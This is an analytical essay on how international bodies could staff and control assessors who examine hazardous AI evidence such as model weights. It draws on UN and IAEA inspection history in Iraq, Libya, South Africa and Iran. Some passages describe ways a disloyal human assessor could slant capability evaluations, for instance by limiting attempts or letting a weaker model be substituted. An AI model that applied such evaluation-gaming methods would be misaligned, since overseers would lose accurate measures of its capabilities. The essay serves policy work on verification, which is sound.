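# Mixed-Nationality Teams and Multi-Party Access Controls for Assessing Hazardous AI Evidence

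## What a disloyal assessor could do

Mixed-nationality teams and multi-party access controls are meant to stop any one person from misusing sensitive work alone. A mixed-nationality team puts people from several states, sometimes rival ones, on the same job. A multi-party access control blocks access until two or more people act together. For example, two officers may each have to turn a key, or a file may open only when three people out of five enter their passwords. Weapons inspectors, nuclear forces and the keepers of cryptographic keys have relied on such arrangements for decades. An international body that polices limits on artificial intelligence would also have reason to want them, because it would have to let people examine dangerous material, and those people might be loyal to their own states.

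In a hypothetical case, a company is training a new AI model in one state, the host state. A second state, the accuser, alleges that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them without human help, which would cross a danger threshold that all the member states agreed on in advance. The accuser has its own large AI company, a close competitor of the first. The international body sends five assessors, who examine the evidence and contribute to the body's formal conclusion, called its finding. They come from the host state, the accuser, a state whose AI industry lags a year or two behind, a state that buys nearly all its AI services from the host state, and a state with no obvious stake. The first three assessors are on secondment, meaning their governments have lent them to the body and still pay their salaries. If the finding is positive (the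 model has crossed the threshold), the company must stop training.

Nobody has set up such a body across the rival powers, but people have proposed its parts. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that governments should agree on warning signs, such as a sharp movement toward dangerous cyber capabilities, and that specified development steps should slow or pause when those signs appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty under which a technical body could order a pause in any monitored training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

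Political agreement lags behind the drafting. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But at talks in Shenzhen that November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The available methods of checking AI commitments also vary in maturity and need further research and testing, according to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

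### What the five assessors would see

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions to trillions of them in current systems. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, so the weights are the most valuable thing in the building.

The assessors would also need to run capability tests, in which they set the model tasks and score the results. In the example, they might give it a hundred programs with hidden flaws and count how many it breaks into. If it does well, the test produces a folder of working attacks, which is dangerous too. The assessors may also ask how the company trained the model, since behaviour alone leaves some questions open. One, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is whether a model is open to misuse because someone trained its safeguards away or because the intended safeguards were too weak.

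Hazardous AI evidence is material that people need in order to judge an AI system but that could cause harm if disclosed. It includes model weights, dangerous test outputs and training methods. Assessors would have to handle at least some of it, though how much may depend on the finding.

### Four harms

A disloyal assessor from the lagging state could leak the model's weights, and with a copy that state's industry could close its gap almost immediately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when developers publish a model's weights, no one can recall them and users can more easily remove the safeguards. A copy held secretly by a foreign ministry would be no easier to recall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts any unauthorised access as a leak, whether or not the weights become public, but treats the narrow access needed to check compliance separately. Under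 that definition, an assessor who is allowed to test the model still leaks it by copying the weights.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, so an assessor who wants to steal a copy needs a storage device or an open network connection, and time to use it unobserved. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues' draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from the training facility. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop an assessor from memorizing a training technique that fits in two sentences and leaving with it.

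The accuser's assessor may not care about the weights at all, since the accuser's own company has a model about as good. The accuser might instead want the assessor to collect intelligence on the host state beyond the mandate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argued that a monitor checking only the size of a training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities support national-security work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. An assessor could learn all this without touching the model, by observing the site or reading the records that a monitor would ask for. Such intelligence would hurt the host state in particular, whereas leaked attack code can hurt anyone who uses the software it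 targets. The worry has a precedent in UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, which governments used to gather intelligence of their own.

The limits of an assessor's mandate depend partly on how a treaty is drafted, and the draft treaty's provisions fit together awkwardly. Inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only information pertinent to the agreement. Yet the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, for their own verification efforts. Another article says that states will not gain access to models they did not train. One can probably reconcile these clauses, but American and Chinese assessors under such a treaty would have much less need to spy on the results, because their governments would receive them anyway. Assessors from other states would have no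 such entitlement, so for them reporting the results home would be disloyal.

A disloyal assessor with a say in how the tests are run could slant the finding without stealing or snooping. The number of attempts the model is allowed can largely determine the result. Suppose the model succeeds at the decisive task in one attempt out of twenty. An assessor who allows a single attempt has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a success. With fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. The assessor could defend either choice, since a patient attacker can make fifty attempts and an ordinary customer might make one.

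Assessors also face larger choices of the same sort, such as which version of a system to test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that where anyone can download the weights, assessors should judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Where the company keeps the weights, assessors can judge the system as customers use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. The company in the example keeps its weights, so the host state's assessor can cite a respectable framework to argue that the monitored product is the right thing to test. The accuser's assessor can reply that thieves and insiders will not leave the monitoring switched on. One of them may be lying about the motive, but the arguments would sound the same either way.

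Underestimating a model is easier than overestimating it, because a model that fails a badly designed test looks just like a model that cannot do the task. Developers know this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the elements these policies share, an intention to run evaluations that do not understate a model's full capabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described the science of evaluations as still in its early stages, so a slanted test that would stand out against accepted practice in a mature field can pass for an honest difference of opinion. They also listed a cruder problem, making sure that the model under test is the correct one. An assessor in charge of that check could let the company substitute a weaker model, and every later test would then accurately measure the wrong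 model.

A finding of low hazard benefits the host state, its company, and the state that buys its AI from them. The accuser benefits from a finding of high hazard because its competitor has to stop, and the lagging state might also want one because it would gain time to catch up. So the host state's own assessor, who has the least reason to steal the weights, perhaps has the strongest reason to slant the finding.

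An assessor whose role is essential can block the assessment without knowing any secrets. They can refuse to sign, dispute each procedure, claim to be ill before the decisive session or decline to enter a password. Who gains from the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In the example, the company keeps training until there is a positive finding, so each week of delay helps the host state, and the model may grow more capable while the five argue about it.

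Reversing the default changes who benefits from a missing signature. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a week's work for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, may not begin until inspectors representing the United States and China have approved it in writing at the site. Either may withhold approval, so an inspector who never signs can freeze a rival's project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals that go further, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Blocking is the purpose of those schemes, so whether a veto is legitimate or disloyal depends on who decided on it and under what rule. An outsider who sees an inspector decline to sign may be unable to tell which it is.

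Writing on cooperation between rivals has dealt more with protecting secrets than with protecting verdicts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* groups the risks under four headings: advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere, advancing a rival's in particular, exposing sensitive information, and giving motivated actors an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). These headings cover leaking and spying but not slanting or blocking, presumably because the paper is about joint research, which has no verdict to slant or delay. A backdoor is a real danger, but the body could avoid most of it by having assessors test only a copy of the model, never the company's working system.

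### Why vetting is not enough

Governments usually guard against disloyal insiders through security vetting. Investigators check a person's identity, criminal record, debts, foreign ties and past jobs, interview people who know them, and look for lies or anything a hostile service could use as leverage. The government then grants or refuses a clearance. A body with staff from many states may be unable to rely on this alone. It has no investigators who can conduct interviews in five countries. Each clearance also reflects one government's confidence in a person's loyalty to that government, and although allies often honour one another's clearances by agreement, rivals do not. Finally, vetting looks for things people hide, and the accuser's assessor may have no debts, no secret contacts and nothing to confess, yet still regard reporting home as a duty. If anything, the home government's vetting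 will have favoured people who see it that way.

Secrecy rules have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and whose statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their duties, with criminal penalties for leaks. Such penalties deter leaks only if some state will prosecute, and the state that received the secret is unlikely to. Daley, who writes about monitoring AI computing, says that "trust the inspector" is not a security architecture. For the most sensitive assessments, Daley wants an "appropriately cleared or jointly trusted panel", though joint trust is harder to secure than clearance.

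### Limiting what one person can do

The alternative is to rely less on loyalty and arrange the work so that one disloyal person can do only limited damage. In the example, the weights might sit on a machine that opens only when several of the five act together. The accuser's assessor and the host state's might work at the same terminal, each watching the other. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later deletions or changes, might list every file anyone opened. The assessor from the lagging state could still want the weights but would need an accomplice, and the people best placed to help come from governments that would be harmed by the theft.

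That protection fails if the assessors collude instead of checking each other. It also creates risks when nobody colludes. A second person at the terminal is another person who could remember a training technique and take it home. And a rule that requires several people to act gives each of them some power to obstruct. If all five assessors must enter a password to open the machine, any one of them can stop the inquiry by refusing.

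The table below sets the main controls against the four harms. Its entries are hypotheses based on how each control is built, and do not yet reflect how it has performed in practice.

| Control | Leaking | Intelligence beyond the mandate | Slanting | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the team by nationality | Some help, if it excludes those with most to gain | Some help, for the same reason | Helps if no group of allies dominates | May worsen it: states can fight over who goes |
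| Limiting the most dangerous documents to certain nationals | Strong for those documents | Little help | May worsen it: the others cannot check the evidence | Little effect |
| Having rivals' nationals watch each other | Helps against copying, not against memory | Weak: both can look around | Some help, if both understand the tests | May worsen it: either can walk out |
| Two-person rule | Helps against copying, not against memory | Weak | Weak, unless both score the tests | May worsen it |
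| Split keys and quorums (a set number of named people must act together) | Strong against theft of stored weights | Almost none | Helps only if the finding also needs a quorum | Depends on how many people must agree |
| Logged joint access | Deters copying and helps to trace it | Some help with files, none with what people see | Some help: shows which tests ran | Little help, though it shows who stalled |

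## Choosing inspection teams by nationality

The simplest protection against a disloyal assessor is to control which countries the assessors come from. An international body can recruit from many states or a few, pay its own staff or borrow them from governments, limit how many come from any one state, and keep nationals of interested states off a case. The state under inspection may also have the right to reject individual assessors. The United Nations tried most of these methods in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, through two successive inspection bodies that it staffed on nearly opposite principles.

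### The recruitment pool

A body can balance nationalities only among people who can do the job. UNSCOM, the UN commission in Iraq, faced this limit as soon as the Security Council set it up in 1991. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told Krasno (1998, *Rolf Ekeus*) that expertise was "the absolute priority" when he picked people and that geography came second.

Ekeus had little choice. There were few chemical weapons experts, but many countries had some because they had studied how to defend against gas. Six or seven countries provided almost all the biological weapons experts. Only the five recognised nuclear powers admitted to having nuclear weapons experts, and China contributed little beyond serving on UNSCOM's advisory commission. Ekeus says he also jokingly asked some states that he believed had undeclared nuclear weapons, and they replied that they had no such experts.

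China refused to send missile specialists too, and Ekeus thought he understood why. He said experts who work side by side every day may keep their national secrets "for a month or two", but then they start telling each other how things are done at home. A government that lends its best people to a mixed team therefore risks revealing its own secrets to the other members, and the governments with the most expertise may stay away.

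### Who pays and who gives the orders

A seconded employee usually relies on the home government for pay, and probably for the next job. The obvious remedy is for the inspection body to hire its own staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them.

That settles who may lawfully give orders, but people can share their government's view without being ordered to. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, provides some evidence of this. Commissioners at both bodies gave advice as individuals and did not formally represent their governments, yet most of UNSCOM's "echoed their country's political views" and some of UNMOVIC's still voiced national concerns. Many commissioners were diplomats, so this may overstate the problem among scientists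 on a UN salary, but I would not expect a contract to remove it.

### Excluding and refusing people

A cap on numbers applies equally to every nationality, but some treaties instead exclude nationals of the states with a stake in the inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let members request an inspection of a suspected test site, but would bar nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rule for challenge inspections, which a member can demand when it suspects another of cheating. There is little experience with either rule, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force and no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first twenty-five years.

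In the hypothetical AI case, this rule would exclude the assessors from the host and accusing states but keep the one from the lagging state, who is the most likely to steal the weights. The team would also lose the nationals of the two states with the strongest AI companies, who probably understand the model best. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty does the opposite and gives the two main rivals' inspectors the power of approval.

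The inspected state usually also has a say in who inspects it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat must send every member "the names, nationalities and ranks" of proposed inspectors, and each member has 30 days to respond in writing about each person, according to the copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A member can object to someone later, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team once it has notice of that inspection. Because a state must object in advance, it cannot tailor its refusals to a particular visit.

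The IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) also requires the state's consent to each inspector. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit. A state may have good grounds to refuse an inspector, such as suspicion of spying, but it can also use this right to exclude inspectors who know where to look.

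### Iraq under UNSCOM

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq could not refuse inspectors because of their nationality, as Kelley (2023) recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley, an American from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, was a deputy leader of the IAEA's Action Team, which handled the nuclear work alongside UNSCOM.

UNSCOM started without an approved budget, so it relied on governments, which seconded and paid almost all of its staff, at headquarters and in the field, and lent much of its equipment. The United States contributed the most. According to Kelley, virtually all the American inspectors on the early nuclear missions came from the intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which made them members of the US intelligence community. The United States also offered its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a force of several hundred with its own aircraft.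 The offer was not taken up, partly because an all-American team would not have been credible after the United States had led the war.

The most productive operation of the period was led by Americans, who made up about 90 per cent of the team. In September 1991, the inspectors raided two office buildings in Baghdad that US intelligence had identified. Iraqi officials took back the documents from the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand theirs over, and Iraqi forces held them in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. The documents the team obtained included two progress reports on Iraq's nuclear weapon programme, which guided inspections for years. On 1 October the *Los Angeles Times* reported, in an article that Kelley cites, that the UN had conceded that inspectors had relayed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington.

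If the UN had insisted on a wide spread of nationalities in 1991, its inspectors might well have missed all this, and it could have reached a wrong finding that looked impartial. The IAEA had no experts of its own on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and nobody at its headquarters knew how to recognise a weapon programme. Kelley thinks the Action Team alone would almost certainly not have discovered Iraq's enrichment plants. Kelley was one of those Americans, but Ekeus, a Swede, gives much the same account of how few countries had the knowledge.

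The American presence also gave Iraq something to object to. In November 1997 Iraq expelled six American inspectors, and most of the hundred or so UNSCOM staff in Baghdad left as well, according to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997). Pulling out nearly everyone denied Iraq the chance to choose its own inspectors, but it left almost none there for a week. Iraq then agreed to take all of them back. Seventy-seven returned, including four Americans, which Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who by then chaired UNSCOM, attributed to ordinary rotation. Although Iraq had backed down over the six Americans, its objections still led UNSCOM's commissioners to discuss recruiting from more countries the next day, as Iraq and Russia wanted.

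### The eavesdropping

Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that some of them had spied, in two separate operations.

UNSCOM knew about the first eavesdropping operation. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and revealed that the units hiding Iraq's weapons were the same ones that guarded Saddam. Inspectors wanted to listen to those units' radios. They began with scanners from Israel, carried in backpacks, and British analysts worked through the tapes, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). In March 1998, American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and planted automatic devices that sent the signals to the US National Security Agency. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. The administration gave Butler and his American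 deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

American officials saw nothing improper in this, because Iraq itself had linked Saddam's bodyguards to his weapons. If the equipment picked up something else of interest, one asked *TIME*, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" But the same recordings could help the UN find a weapon and the United States pick a bombing target, and the agency that processed them decided who received what.

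The second operation was simpler and worse. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad office. The technicians hid antennas in it that intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarised the *Washington Post* investigation that revealed this in March 1999: the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The technicians were intelligence operatives, and at least two others whom the US government lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA, according to the *Post*'s account in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

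The evidence is stronger for the first operation, which Washington admitted. The evidence for the second comes mainly from unnamed officials and documents. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1999 Ekeus denied knowing of such an operation. In 2002 he said on Swedish radio that the United States had used the inspections to seek information on Iraq's security services and Saddam's whereabouts, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). A further claim by Scott Ritter, a former American inspector, has weaker support. He wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it, but he did not offer proof of everything in his book.

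France, Britain and Russia sent intelligence experts to UNSCOM, as the United States did, and Russia's contingent included a senior KGB officer, according to *TIME*. Having rivals on the team did not stop the eavesdropping, which needed only a few technicians with a legitimate reason to touch the equipment.

The reports of U.S. spying badly damaged the inspections. Within two days of the first reports, diplomats doubted that the inspections could survive, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned.

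### The redesign

A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim drew up principles for a successor. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could, limit its use of staff that governments provided free, and seek broad national representation without giving up competence. He also recommended that dealings with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", meaning that governments could pass information to the inspectors but get none back.

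The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999. Its organisational plan, United Nations (2000), put most staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter and called for recruitment from "the broadest possible geographical base". Experts paid by a government could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. The table compares the two bodies, drawing mostly on UNMOVIC's own retrospective.

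| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in Iraq | 1991–1998 | 2002–2003 |
| Employer | Governments seconded and paid almost all staff | The UN, on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
| Choice of staff | Expertise first, geographical spread where possible | More weight on spread, with expertise still important |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; others learned on the job | Several weeks for all inspectors |
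| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Commercial purchases, plus some from governments |
| Intelligence | Close cooperation with a few governments | Inward flow only |

By November 2002, when inspections were about to resume, UNMOVIC had a team of about 270 people from 44 countries. It included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons, according to Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). Other reports from that month give slightly different figures, such as 48 countries or some 30 Americans. Americans were the largest of those four groups but only a tenth of the team. The French and Russians together outnumbered the Americans and British by 47 to 40. This mattered because France and Russia had wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq, while the United States and Britain had wanted to keep them.

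UNMOVIC was less separate from governments than the plan suggests. The UN paid all the staff, but governments had nominated about half of them, and the rest had answered advertisements. When Iraq's foreign minister asked for a guarantee against spies, UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated", and promised to dismiss anyone caught.

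### What the redesign cost

The first loss was experience. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* reported that three-quarters of the inspectors had never worked in Iraq, and quoted a former UN bioweapons inspector who warned that "almost everything we saw was ambiguous" there. UNMOVIC acknowledged in its retrospective that few people had produced biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and that they came from very few states. Even chemical process engineers and missile engineers with the right background were hard to find. UNMOVIC had planned to rotate staff between fieldwork and analysis, but had so few experienced people that the two divisions competed for them.

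Nationality was only part of the cause. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and inspections had stopped for four years. Many governments seconded their best experts at first and less experienced ones later. Inspectors were often unavailable for a second visit to a site, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about it. UNMOVIC partly made up for the lost experience with training and a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could call in at short notice.

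The loss of intelligence is harder to measure. When Ekeus first wrote to governments in 1991 asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons, only the United States answered. A body that depends on so few sources has little bargaining power, and the one-way rule limited even the feedback UNMOVIC could give governments. UNMOVIC conceded in its retrospective that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing, but did not say how much they withheld. But governments had also hesitated to trust UNSCOM with secrets, because other governments' employees worked there.

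The inspectors also depended on member states in ways that hiring policy could not fix. A member state supplied the encryption for their messages, and they knew that some advanced countries might be able to read them. They accepted this because their priority was to keep Iraq from reading the messages, and a purpose-built system would have been expensive with no guarantee of being safer. That priority would be wrong for an AI body, because its most capable members may be the most likely to steal its information.

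### Iran and the right to refuse

Iran later showed that a state can hamper inspections without breaking the rules. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors in Iran and included experts on uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted the step, but said it seriously affected the agency's ability to do its work. Iran presented the withdrawal as a response to political pressure from the United States and three European powers.

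Other inspectors kept working, so Iran could say that it was still cooperating. This makes selective refusal harder to respond to than a ban on everyone. The agency can propose equally qualified replacements, but they will not have spent years learning what a particular plant normally looks like. The Board can consider repeated refusals but cannot force a state to admit anyone. When Iraq selectively expelled inspectors in 1997, UNSCOM withdrew most of its staff. Doing the same in Iran would have been a serious setback for the IAEA, because it could no longer have monitored a working enrichment programme.

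The dispute over individual inspectors was followed by a larger one in July 2025, when Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites. The agency's inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, but at the end of the year the agency still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites.

An AI body could make selective refusal less effective by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's timing rule and limiting how many people a state may reject. It could also keep several assessors familiar with each major company, so that no state could exclude all the relevant experience with a single refusal. These measures would not help against a state that refuses all inspections.

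### What balance can and cannot do

A balanced team makes a finding harder to dismiss as one country's work. In its retrospective, UNMOVIC credits its wide spread of nationalities with making it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. It adds that inspectors from countries without weapons expertise brought other viewpoints, which "could temper or alter judgments". UNMOVIC was judging itself, but the contrast with UNSCOM supports its view. *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002) shows that Iraq was still using the spying affair against UNSCOM in September 2002, when it sent the Security Council a letter quoting Ekeus's remarks.

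Mixing nationalities helps most to prevent slanted reports if members can put their disagreement on record. UNSCOM's team leaders signed each report and wrote its conclusions, but Ekeus said that members who disagreed were expected to record their disagreement in it. Everyone on a team from one country may share the same blind spot or instructions, whereas a leader who slants a mixed team's conclusions risks a written objection from someone with different loyalties.

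Yet a government that dislikes a finding can reject it on other grounds. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA's nuclear team documented the absence of any nuclear programme. According to Kelley, the United States kept pressing that team to say that issues remained unsettled. By March, the American government was the one that most needed persuading. The modest number of Americans on the team did not persuade it, and the invasion went ahead that month.

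Balancing a team by nationality does very little to prevent leaking and spying, and it can increase the risk. Suppose each assessor has a 10 per cent chance of secretly reporting home, independently of the others. With five assessors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. With twenty, it is about 88 per cent. In practice, assessors from states with no use for the secret may pose less risk, but each added nationality gives another government a possible source. A cap of one assessor per state would not change this, because one person can pass on a secret.

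## Limiting the most dangerous documents to certain nationals

Inspectors have restricted access to nuclear weapon designs to nationals of states that already know how to build the weapons. A French or American weapons engineer who reads a smuggled blueprint learns little that their government doesn't already know, but an engineer from a state without nuclear weapons might take home new information.

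### Why the circle has five members

The practice is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other members to seek or receive such help. Neither article mentions inspectors, but showing a bomb design to a Brazilian or Japanese inspector could amount to helping Brazil or Japan. Kelley concludes that inspectors with access to weapon information will have to come from the five nuclear-weapon states. That would exclude most IAEA inspectors, since the inspectorate typically includes nationals of more than 100 states without nuclear weapons. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002 tried to avoid this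 problem with information barriers, but nobody put its system into practice.

Besides the right nationality, a person reading these documents needs expertise in bomb design and a security clearance, and most French citizens have neither. The IAEA does not vet its own staff, so it relies on France to judge the French engineer and on the United States to judge the American. It is therefore trusting the government that cleared each engineer rather than the engineer, who may still report everything home. That hardly matters for a bomb design, since the home government has better ones, but it matters more for the finding and for whatever else the engineer sees.

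### Libya's two shopping bags

In December 2003 Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme and declared that it had drawings and instructions for building a bomb. They had come from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that IAEA inspectors received them in two white plastic bags that came from an Islamabad tailor's shop.

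The IAEA sealed the originals on 31 December. The seal doesn't keep anyone out, but opening the container leaves a trace, so if an inspector later finds the seal intact, the contents should be unchanged. Copies had already gone to Britain and the United States, so the seal could not keep the design from them, but it preserved an original against which anyone with access could check the copies.

On 20 January 2004 two IAEA inspectors, both trained weapon engineers, had one day to review the documents. One was Kelley, and the other was French and led the agency's Iraq office. The documents were then resealed and sent to Washington, where American experts were to open them in the presence of UN officials, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004).

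The IAEA's director general first wanted to destroy the drawings in Libya, but realised that they were important legal evidence. The agency refused to keep them in Vienna because it had no security procedures to protect them. Even the American mission there lacked certification to handle weapon designs, so the drawings went to the US Department of Energy. They remained IAEA property, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) recorded that they were still outside Libya under the agency's seal.

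Under this arrangement, a government supplies the safe, and the international body keeps ownership of the contents and a way to detect tampering. This works only if the government cooperates. In early 2003, a French-led IAEA team in Baghdad made two exact copies of each hard drive it examined at Iraqi trading companies. The team calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit, and left one copy with Iraqi officials under IAEA seal so that Iraq could prove any tampering. After the invasion, an FBI team found sealed drives and asked the IAEA what they were. The agency replied that the drives were its property and should be returned to Vienna, but according to Kelley they never were, so the agency could not check the seals.

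### Turning the drawings into questions

The two inspectors used their day with the drawings to list the equipment and materials Libya would need to make the parts, such as particular machine tools and high explosives. They planned their visits with the Libyan board that ran the weapon programme, and looked for these items at about 20 facilities, including missile factories, explosives plants and scientific institutes. The visits took roughly 30 person-days.

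In the missile factories, they found vacuum induction furnaces, which can melt uranium in the quantities a weapon needs, but Libya was not using them for that. They visited more sites in April, several of them identified from Libya's declaration about its missiles. Some had machine tools that could have supported a weapon programme, but none had a dedicated production line for weapon parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004).

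This step made the secret documents useful to people who were not allowed to read them. An inspector needs no clearance to check whether a factory has a certain kind of furnace. But someone who has seen the design must first identify the furnace as important, and colleagues who have not seen it cannot tell whether the list omits anything.

The public conclusion had to be vaguer because the inspectors' security obligations barred them from confirming or denying that the drawings were accurate. They said that the drawings showed metal and explosive components in an arrangement "consistent with an implosion nuclear weapon", a bomb in which explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium. They added that the IAEA was in no position to model whether the device would work, so their conclusion could fit either a working bomb or a flawed one.

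Within four weeks, newspapers had reported more than that. Warrick and Slevin quoted an expert who had reviewed the blueprints as saying that they specified the torque for the bolts and the glue for the parts. Other sources said that a few key parts were missing and that the design came from China. American, British and IAEA experts had all analysed the documents by then, so the leak could have come from someone other than the two inspectors. Governments without access to the documents still learned more from people with access who had talked than from the official wording.

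The IAEA was never able to confirm Libya's claim that it had done nothing with the documents. In 2004 it called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enriching uranium. In 2008 it concluded that the claim was "not inconsistent" with its findings. The IAEA uses that phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it.

The agency also could not establish that it had every copy, and restricting who reads the inspectors' copy does not protect any others. Libya said that it had received no other weapon documents and nothing in electronic form, which the IAEA called "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for nuke* reports that in 2006 investigators found blueprints for a more advanced and compact bomb on computers owned by Swiss businessmen in the smuggling network. Swiss authorities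 later destroyed the files under IAEA supervision.

### One engineer in South Africa

South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them. It had also destroyed most of the records. The IAEA, unhappy at having lost control of its team in Iraq, staffed the South African visits almost entirely with its own employees. Only one employee was a vetted weapon engineer, again Kelley, who investigated the weapon claims in about 30 person-days.

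Other inspectors spent hundreds of person-days checking the uranium accounts, work that required no knowledge of weapon design. This supported the finding independently of the engineer's judgement, because if all the enriched uranium that South Africa had produced was accounted for, none was left for a hidden bomb.

The weapon assessment is now almost impossible to recheck. The IAEA kept the inspection reports in Vienna and did not share them with member states. It lost the files on day-to-day operations in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them. All the inspectors have retired and many have died. In Iraq, by contrast, the nuclear team's daily reports and photographs went to New York and on to the five permanent members of the Security Council, so copies survived outside the agency.

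Kelley therefore took part in the weapon inspections in all three countries. The French engineer in Libya had also come from the Iraq team. Using the same people brought experience, but any blind spot could carry over from one case to the next. In Libya the pair also visited a biological weapon plant. They could tell it was not nuclear, but could not assess what it was for.

### Iraq's declaration

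In December 2002 Iraq sent the UN a 12,000-page declaration of its weapons programmes. On Friday 6 December all fifteen members of the Security Council agreed to wait the seven to ten days UN experts would need to remove anything that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. According to Preston (2002), the Bush administration decided that evening not to wait and persuaded the other four permanent members to support it.

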